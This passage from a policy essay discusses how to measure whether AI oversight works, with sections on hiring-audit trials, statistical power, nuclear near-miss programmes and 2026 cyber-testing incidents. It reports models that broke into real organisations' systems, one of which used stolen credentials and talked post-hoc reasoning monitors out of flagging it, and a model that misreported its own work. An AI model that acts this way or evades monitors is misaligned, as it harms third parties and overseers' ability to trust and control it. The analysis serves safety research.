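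City lawyers would need to determine what powers the department has before the lottery. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law doesn't give the department power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt's summary of the Comptroller's audit describes proactive enforcement as allowed but rarely used. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If employers could refuse an inspection, the trial would mostly measure the effect of requesting one.

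### Checking compliance from outside

The department shouldn't decide whether its own inspections improved compliance. Researchers could train searchers who don't know which employers the department inspected, and have two of them search for each employer's audit and notices for up to 30 minutes. One round would take about 2,680 hours of searching. The searchers should do one round before the draw and another at least a year after the last inspection, because the law requires a new audit every year. They should save a copy of everything they find, since some employers replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

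Two reviewers would then separately score each audit against a fixed list of the law's requirements. They should report how often they agree, because the city and the Comptroller's staff reached such different conclusions from the same documents.

### Measuring disparity with matched applications

To measure discrimination directly, researchers could send a pair of fictitious applications to each job. The two applicants would have equivalent experience and education, but one would have a name that employers usually associate with white people and the other a name usually associated with Black people. They would send the two applications in random order and record which applicants the employer invited to an interview.

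disparity = share of pairs where only the white-named applicant gets an invitation − share where only the Black-named applicant does

A single pair is weak evidence, because an employer with room for one more interview might pick either applicant by chance. Over thousands of pairs, these chance differences should roughly cancel out, so a persistent gap between the names is evidence of discrimination. The result doesn't depend on the employer's records or on who else applies, and it reflects what human recruiters do with the software's scores. Researchers would also see notices that employers send only to applicants, which the students in the 2023 study couldn't see.

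The method covers only the first stage of hiring, since a fictitious person can't attend a video interview. Software may ignore names but respond to a college or ZIP code associated with race. Researchers can vary those details too, but an employer may have a legitimate reason to prefer one college. The applications also take up recruiters' time, so researchers would need ethical and legal approval and should turn down every invitation immediately.

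The same idea works on software alone. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an algorithm that changes the protected characteristics in an application, scores it again and flags the application if the decision changes. Inspectors could use this test to find faults quickly. It would miss a tool that used postcodes as a substitute for race, unless the inspectors also changed the postcode. Its results also couldn't be the trial's main outcome unless researchers had access to the tools at uninspected employers.

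### How many employers the trial needs

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which is called 80% power. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum, squared, is about 7.85. If p₁ is the share of employers that post an audit without inspections and p₂ is the share with them, then

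employers per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the trial needs

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430 employers per group

If inspectors reach only 80% of the chosen employers, the average rise shrinks from 5 points to 4. Since the formula squares the difference, researchers can divide 430 by 0.8² to get about 670 employers per group. This slightly overestimates the number needed, because putting 5% and 9% into the formula gives about 635. If inspections reached every chosen employer and raised posting to 15%, the larger effect would require only about 140 employers per group.

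These numbers work for comparing inspected and uninspected customers of the same vendors. Comparing different vendors takes more employers, because the customers of one vendor tend to behave alike. Researchers multiply the sample size by

1 + (employers per vendor − 1) × correlation between customers of the same vendor

With 67 employers per vendor and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 4.3, so the trial would need about 1,850 employers per group instead of 430. The trial above could still test whether inspecting some of a vendor's customers led the others to post audits, but it would have 80% power only if their posting rate rose from 5% to about 12%.

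A different formula applies when researchers count harmful events, such as injuries. The number of events then matters more than the number of firms:

events per group = 2 × 7.85 ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the rate of harm with inspections divided by the rate without them, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Fall in harm | r | Average events needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | about 33 |
| 9% | 0.91 | about 1,760 |
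| 3% | 0.97 | about 16,900 |

The California study found that injuries fell by about 9%, and being chosen in the federal OSHA lottery reduced serious injuries by about 3%. An AI regulator that expects similar effects should plan for thousands of events, before allowing for clustering. The formula is approximate, so to detect a halving it would be safer to aim for somewhat more than 33 events.

Test applications need far larger samples, because employers often invite only one applicant in a pair by chance. Suppose employers invite only the white-named applicant in 10% of pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 7%, a disparity of 3 percentage points. Detecting a halving of that disparity takes about 11,800 pairs per group, and detecting a 9% fall takes about 364,000.

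### What a city could afford

The department would have to make 536 inspections to cover 80% of 670 employers. In the two years that the Comptroller examined, it reviewed only 32 companies, using published documents. If each inspection took two people one week, the programme would need about 23 full-time staff for a year. That seems possible for a large city but would be a big commitment to one law. A cheaper first trial could choose 215 employers, inspect about 170 of them, and compare all 215 with 215 others. That would be enough to detect an effect if inspections tripled the posting rate.

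Measuring disparity would be much harder. A vendor's repairs could help all its customers, so researchers would compare the 1,340 employers whose vendors were drawn for inspection with the other 1,340. Nine pairs of applications per employer would give about 12,000 pairs in each group. If similarity between customers of the same vendor doubled the number of pairs needed, researchers would send each employer 36 applications, or about 96,000 in total. That would be enough to detect an effect only if the average disparity fell by half. If inspections could improve the software at only half of the employers, halving the disparity there would lower the average by a quarter, and researchers would have to send each employer about 140 applications.

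A trial in one city can therefore show whether inspections lead employers to post better audits, but it probably can't detect a modest reduction in discrimination. The researchers should say so in advance, so that nobody mistakes an inconclusive result on disparity for evidence that inspections don't work. They could improve their chances of detecting a reduction by sending more applications to large employers that advertise many similar jobs, or by combining their results with those from other places that adopt a similar law.

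### How the trial could go wrong

Several plausible responses to inspection could make the results misleading. Each would leave signs that researchers could look for:

| Problem | Sign | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Employers claim that the law doesn't cover them | Inspectors visit, but posting hardly rises and many files end with "not covered" | Record how recruiters actually use each score, and have outside reviewers judge coverage |
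| A vendor changes its tool for everyone | Disparity falls equally at inspected and uninspected customers of the same vendor | Compare vendors that were drawn with those that weren't, and record the date of each new version |
| Employers drop the tool | Posting stays low while the software disappears from application pages | Keep these employers in the trial and continue sending test applications |
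| Employers publish only flattering audits | Posted ratios improve but test applications show no change | Compare each employer's posted ratios with the test results for similar jobs |
| Recruiters recognise the test applications | Invitations to both applicants fall sharply after the first few pairs | Vary the wording and spread the applications over the year |

If rival vendors copied a repair, disparity would fall in every group and the trial would underestimate the benefit of inspections.

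Perhaps the most likely problem is that employers will claim the law doesn't cover them, as 23 of the 26 that replied in 2023 did. Some will be right. Others may change how they describe their hiring process without changing the process, for example by stating that recruiters give more weight to their own judgement than to the score. Inspectors could test this by checking how often recruiters advanced someone with a low score in a random sample of past applications. If that almost never happened, the score was probably deciding who advanced.

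Dropping the tool is harder to interpret, because whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces it. Suppose inspections lead 40 of the 670 chosen employers to post an audit and another 60 to give up their software. The posting rate would rise by only 6 percentage points, although 100 employers had responded. An employer might also drop the tool only for jobs in New York City, as one did in 2023. Researchers could then send matched applications to its jobs in New Jersey, where it still used the software, and compare the change in disparity in the two places.

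## Measuring oversight of a few developers and of rare disasters

The New York trial is feasible because the city has thousands of employers. Only about half a dozen companies develop frontier AI models, and the harms people fear most from those models are disasters that may not happen for decades, if ever. Researchers can learn much less here from lotteries, cutoffs and comparisons over time, so they have to rely more on experiments inside a single company, near misses and records of individual decisions.

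### What six developers can prove

Suppose a regulator picks three of six developers by lottery and inspects them. An independent team then ranks all six by the number of serious faults in their models. The best result for the regulator is that the three inspected developers have the fewest serious faults. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so if inspections did nothing, chance would still produce that result in 1 draw out of 20. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.05.

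That figure applies to a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. The more usual two-sided test, which can also detect harm, doubles it to 0.10. The trial could then never produce a significant result, even if inspections removed every fault.

Matching developers in pairs of similar size makes most trials more precise, but here it would leave only 8 possible draws (2 × 2 × 2) and raise the smallest p-value to 0.125. Two more developers would help a lot, because there are 70 ways to choose four from eight. The regulator could also hold a new lottery each year, which over two years would give 400 combinations of draws (20 × 20) and a smallest p-value of 0.0025. However, a developer that hires a security team because of a first-year inspection will still have that team in the second year, when the developer may be in the uninspected group. The trial would then understate the effect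 of inspections.

### What quiet years can prove

Suppose that without oversight, a disaster happens on average once in every 50 developer-years, where a developer-year is one company operating for one year. Six developers would take a little over eight years to accumulate 50 developer-years. If the regulator begins inspections and nothing goes wrong in that time, its supporters will probably say that inspections work. But the chance of a quiet period is

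e^(−expected number of disasters) = e^(−1) ≈ 37%

even if inspections do nothing. The table compares useless inspections with inspections that halve the risk.

| Disasters in 50 developer-years | If inspections do nothing | If inspections halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 61% |
| One | 37% | 30% |
| Two or more | 26% | 9% |

Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should put the probability that inspections work at 62% after a quiet period and 45% after a single disaster. Neither outcome is strong evidence, although a disaster would almost certainly affect the politics of inspections.

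Waiting longer isn't practical. Researchers need an average of about 33 events per group to detect a halving of harm, according to the formula used for the New York trial. At these rates, that would take 2,200 developer-years in each group, or more than 700 years with three developers in each. The calculation also assumes that the risk per year stays constant, which is implausible when companies release more capable models every few months.

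### Experiments inside one developer

A single developer makes thousands of smaller decisions that researchers can randomise. The simplest experiment randomises when outside testers report the faults they find. Suppose testers find 200 moderate faults in a company's models. They tell the company about a random 100 immediately and about the rest after 60 days. By day 60, the company has fixed 70 of the reported faults and 40 of the others, which its own staff presumably found. The testers' reports therefore raised the repair rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Without the delayed group for comparison, the testers might have claimed credit for all 70 repairs.

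Testers should report anything dangerous at once and leave it out of the experiment. They should also put related faults in the same group, because one repair may fix several of them.

The regulator could also randomise which risks outsiders test. Before each release, a lottery might choose four of eight risk areas, such as fraud, hacking or advice on self-harm, for extra outside testing. A separate team would later measure failures in all eight. Each release has 70 possible draws, so even two releases would allow a much stronger test than a lottery between companies. The main difficulty is that the company might move safety staff from the other areas to the four chosen ones. Failures would then fall in the chosen areas and rise in the others, and comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit of outside testing. Researchers could detect this by recording where staff worked and comparing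 failures in the other areas with their level before the lottery.

The regulator could randomise the dates of its checks on a company's internal security. It might visit in ten randomly chosen weeks each year and compare how carefully staff review the actions of AI agents in those weeks and in the rest of the year. As in the hospital study, this would measure only the temporary effect of a visit.

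These experiments need the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it, and their results may apply only to that company. A developer that volunteers probably responds better to criticism than one that refuses. Repeating an experiment at several developers would show how much the effect varies. The regulator should keep the most important safety tests compulsory for every model and randomise only what it adds to them.

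### A comparison built from other developers

If only one developer is subject to a new rule, researchers can try to build a synthetic control from the others, as the study of Germany's hate speech law did with other countries. Suppose developer A fails 8 of every 1,000 safety tests before the rule, B fails 10 and C fails 5. A mixture of 60% B and 40% C also gives 8, and suppose it has matched A for several years. After the rule, B fails 8 and C fails 4, so the mixture predicts 6.4 for A. If A actually fails 5, the rule's estimated effect is 1.4 fewer failures per 1,000 tests.

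To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation as if each of the other developers in turn had been the regulated one. If A has the largest gap of the six, the p-value is 1 in 6, or about 17%. With Germany and 21 other countries, the p-value could be as low as 1 in 22. The small number of developers is therefore a problem for this method too.

The method also needs a long record of the same test at every company, and a developer's failure rate can jump whenever it releases a new model. A mixture that matched A's last two models may not predict the failure rate of its next one well. State laws such as New York's apply to all the large developers at once, so they leave few suitable companies for comparison.

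### Testing one link at a time

Oversight reduces harm only if a series of steps all work, and researchers can test many of the steps separately. They can plant faults to see whether evaluators find and report them. They can also give safety committees at many companies the same realistic test report, with or without a clear recommendation against release, and compare their decisions. If no committee acts on the report, oversight is unlikely to work by influencing such committees, however good the testing is. If committees do act, later steps may still fail, so testing one step is better at showing that a regime is ineffective than at proving that it works. Committee members may also act more cautiously in an exercise than when a real product launch is at stake.

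A 2025 biology trial, though it did not test whether oversight works, gives some idea of how much work new experiments in AI take. The research group Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted basic laboratory tasks in molecular biology. AI seemed to help with individual steps, but it had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks, which surprised many experts.

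Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about 12 times as much as the OSHA lottery study, and took four people more than a year. The OSHA researchers could use existing inspections and records, while Active Site had to create everything, starting with the laboratory tasks. Finding skilled people to run the trial was a bigger obstacle than money. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial, so the results were becoming dated when it finished. The results also covered only one danger, novices doing laboratory work, and provided little evidence about what AI could do for a team of experts.

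A study of how oversight affects frontier developers would probably face the same problems unless regulators collect data as part of their ordinary work. Experiments on how companies respond to findings may stay useful longer than measurements of one model, since a company's management changes more slowly than its products.

### Counting near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators also have too few disasters to count, so they count precursors, which are events that could have led to a disaster if more had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

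The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes how NRC staff screen the reports that plants must file about certain failures. For each event that might matter, staff use a computer model of the plant to calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already failed. For example, if a storm cuts off a plant's outside power, they calculate how likely its backup generators and pumps were to fail as well. An event generally counts as a precursor if it carried or added a risk of core damage of at least one in a million. The NRC calls it "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

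In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports, analysed 24 potential precursors and identified ten precursors, including one that no plant had reported (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). It identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors would therefore be a poor measure of safety, because plants could eliminate dozens of minor ones and still leave most of the risk.

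Hunter found no significant increase in precursors over the decade and takes this as an indication that the NRC's oversight remains effective. This inference is weak because precursors might have stayed rare for another reason: plants had good commercial reasons to avoid accidents. There are also no plants without oversight to compare them with. The test could also easily miss a real change. A comparison of two five-year periods averaging about 37 precursors each would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the rate roughly halved or doubled.

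Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from the NRC's own inspection findings. Better inspectors might therefore find more precursors even if plants became safer, just as better record-keeping can raise the number of reported injuries.

The programme seems more useful for finding specific weaknesses. Emergency diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the past three years, equalling the highest number on record. That trend isn't statistically significant either, but it gives inspectors a good reason to look at the generators.

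### Models that entered real systems in 2026

Several AI developers had near misses this year during tests of their models' hacking skills. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected.

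Meta disclosed a similar case in August. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), configuration errors led to the incidents at Meta and Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's agent found and exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a badly configured outside test (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

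The number of precursors in these cases depends on what one counts. Anthropic now reports four incidents, which involved seven test runs and four models. The same testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026). If one firm's mistakes left internet access open in most of these cases, they are weaker evidence about the industry than the same number of unrelated failures would be.

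Public databases don't solve the problem. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries that appear to describe a single intrusion by a Meta model. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes it as harm to property, but *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records that no damage occurred.

### Whether these events predict disasters

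The case for treating the intrusions as precursors is that a model that caused a disaster over the internet would probably have to do some of the same things. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. Against this, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned tasks, never tried to hide their actions and didn't coordinate with one another. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products.

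Scoring these events as the NRC would requires estimating how likely each remaining barrier was to fail. AI researchers can restart a model many times from the middle of an incident and see what it does, which is impossible with a reactor. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the incident, the model continued the attack in most runs. The real outcome was therefore luckier than it first appeared, and a precursor score should reflect the usual outcome.

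Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. However, monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because they accepted its argument that nothing it attacked was real. This matters a lot for the arithmetic. Suppose that a model continues its attack in 60% of reruns, that a monitor misses 10% of attacks, and that outsiders fail to contain 5% of those it misses. If these failures are independent, the chance of serious harm is

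0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.3%

But if the reasoning that leads the model to continue also makes the monitor fail every time, the chance rises to 3%. Multiplying the failure rates as if they were independent can therefore make a near miss look much less serious than it was.

Deciding what the events are precursors to is harder. The NRC calculates the chance of one well-defined outcome, damage to a reactor core, using detailed models of how it could happen. AI has no agreed equivalent. A regulator could begin with a narrow outcome, such as malicious code from a model running on more than 1,000 outside systems, and estimate the chance that each event would have led to it. The regulator would learn little from these estimates about other disasters, such as a model helping someone to make a weapon.

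Even nuclear power has had too few accidents to show whether precursor scores are accurate. The NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and 262 of them passed the precursor threshold, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. In that period, the only meltdown at a US commercial plant was at Three Mile Island.

AI researchers can at least check whether minor events predict more serious ones, and the early evidence is mixed. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in earlier models, but its checks before release gave no warning of anything this severe. A better test would record small rule breaches by every developer's models, such as using a password they weren't supposed to use, and see whether the models with more breaches later cause more serious incidents.

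Small breaches may also be common enough to use as an outcome in a trial. With about 1,000 breaches in each group, researchers could detect a fall of roughly 12%. They would need considerably more breaches if many came from the same faulty test environment.

### Whether counting discourages disclosure

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Outsiders often learn about such events only if the developer looks for them and reports what it finds. TechSpot reports in *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google kept its May incidents quiet for months, until The Wall Street Journal wrote about them.

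If a regulator ranked developers by their number of incidents, disclosure would become even less attractive. A developer that never searched its logs would report zero, and Anthropic would look worse than Meta partly because it searched so thoroughly. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts covered a much wider range of tests. By then, an incident from January had raised its total to four.

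There is little direct evidence that counting has this effect on AI companies. No official ranking existed, so one can't have caused Google's delay. Disclosure can also encourage more disclosure. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and called on other developers to do the same.

Another risk arises when a regulator judges its own performance by a count of events, because its staff then have a reason to score a borderline event just below the threshold. In the 1990s, for example, the NRC had a goal of "no more than one event per year" that was a significant precursor (NRC 1999).

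Aviation has partly solved the problem by separating reports from punishment. US pilots can report a near miss to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, and that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" excludes them.

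An AI regulator could require every developer to search its logs in the same way and publish how many runs it searched and how many incidents it found. An outside team would repeat the search on a random sample. Fines should be much higher for hiding an incident than for having one. Automated searches won't find everything, so the regulator should also accept reports from staff and victims. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

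### Tracing a decision

Sometimes the effect of oversight depends on one decision that nobody can repeat. Researchers can still trace the decision by establishing what a check found, who learned of it, who had the power to act and what they would otherwise have done. They then look for evidence that fits one explanation but not the others.

OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it wasn't reliable enough to release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was shelving the model for safety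 reasons, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Zeff writes that the launch was only days or weeks away, which supports the view that the tests changed the decision. The case is therefore good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at a leading developer.

The case can't show that outside oversight works, because OpenAI's own staff ran the tests. New state laws, the summer's intrusions or the fear of lawsuits may have made managers more cautious, but we can't tell from public accounts how much each mattered. OpenAI might also have had commercial reasons to wait for the more capable models it was already planning. No one knows how much harm the release would have caused. If OpenAI hadn't cancelled it, the company might have released the model with extra safeguards, or withdrawn it after a week of complaints. The public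 is also more likely to hear about a cancelled release than about a bad result that managers overruled, so we can't infer from one cancellation how often tests change decisions.

Better records would make such cases much more informative. Before each outside test, a developer could file a dated note with the regulator listing its planned release date, its safeguards, its own test results and the score that would make it reconsider its plans. Suppose outsiders test 40 models and the developer changes its plans for six of them after a bad result. Investigators could check whether something else explains those six changes, and whether the developer ignored equally bad results for any of the other 34.

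### Simulated regulators

A simulation can repeat a decision thousands of times with and without oversight, but its results follow from its assumptions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, several types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, language models play the organisations and decide how to spend their budgets, while in others the organisations follow fixed rules.

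The main experiment compared public benchmarks with benchmarks whose questions and scoring weights were kept secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. Someone could test whether the same happens with real benchmarks by comparing scores and user ratings before and after one becomes private.

Dave and colleagues call their simulation a way to generate hypotheses, which is the right way to use it. It isn't evidence about what real companies would do. They built in a mismatch between what benchmarks reward and what customers need, and they acknowledge that the structure of the simulation partly defines the gap. They also assume that 7% of incidents are critical and that spending on safety makes incidents less likely. If a simulated regulator made developers spend more on safety, incidents would fall because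 of that second assumption.

### Whether rules should wait for evidence

If nobody can measure how oversight affects disasters, governments have to decide how much evidence to demand before they regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that require heavy commitments. The paper also quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wants new rules only once we understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

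The best argument for this position is that plausible rules often fail. Gujarat's audit system was strict on paper for more than a decade, but most of its reports were unreliable. A law based on a mistaken idea of the danger can direct safety staff toward the wrong problem and reassure the public without protecting it. Laws are also hard to repeal once companies, auditors and officials have built their work around them.

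Casper and colleagues reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from emerging. Companies hold most of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect the harder ones. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

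They also point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. If each launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

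This distinction is useful and narrows the disagreement considerably, because Bommasani and co-authors also call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that they don't say what regulators should do about them. But process rules vary widely in the burden they impose. Registering a model takes little work, whereas an independent assessment can take several experts months and expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues also criticise five of the 17 authors for not disclosing ties to industry. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that their argument is wrong.

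People who worry mainly about the cost of regulation have a stronger objection. Supporters of a new rule often promise to adopt it now and evaluate it later. At the frontier, that evaluation could be centuries away, so supporters might never have to show that a costly rule is worthwhile. Meanwhile, developers would pay for it every year, small companies might struggle to compete, and patients or scientists might wait longer for useful tools.

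The problem with this objection is that no one has to show that inaction is worthwhile either. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and six developers each have a 1 in 50 chance of causing one each year. The expected loss is $1.2 billion a year, so a rule that costs $120 million a year covers its cost if it reduces the risk by 10%. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is only $12 million a year, and the same rule would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every disaster. Reasonable people's estimates of the risk differ by at least this factor of 100, and no trial of oversight can establish whose estimate is right.

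The standard of evidence should therefore depend on how burdensome a rule is and how easily a government can reverse it. Requirements to keep logs, search them for incidents and record release decisions in advance impose a fairly small burden and produce the data that every method in this section needs. A long delay to a useful model needs a stronger case, though that case can rest on precursors and tests of single links, because waiting for a disaster as proof would defeat the purpose. A legislature can also give a burdensome rule an expiry date and specify in the law which findings would justify renewing it. A rule requiring outside testing, for example, might be renewed if evaluators find most planted faults and developers fix a larger share of the faults they hear about than of those they don't.
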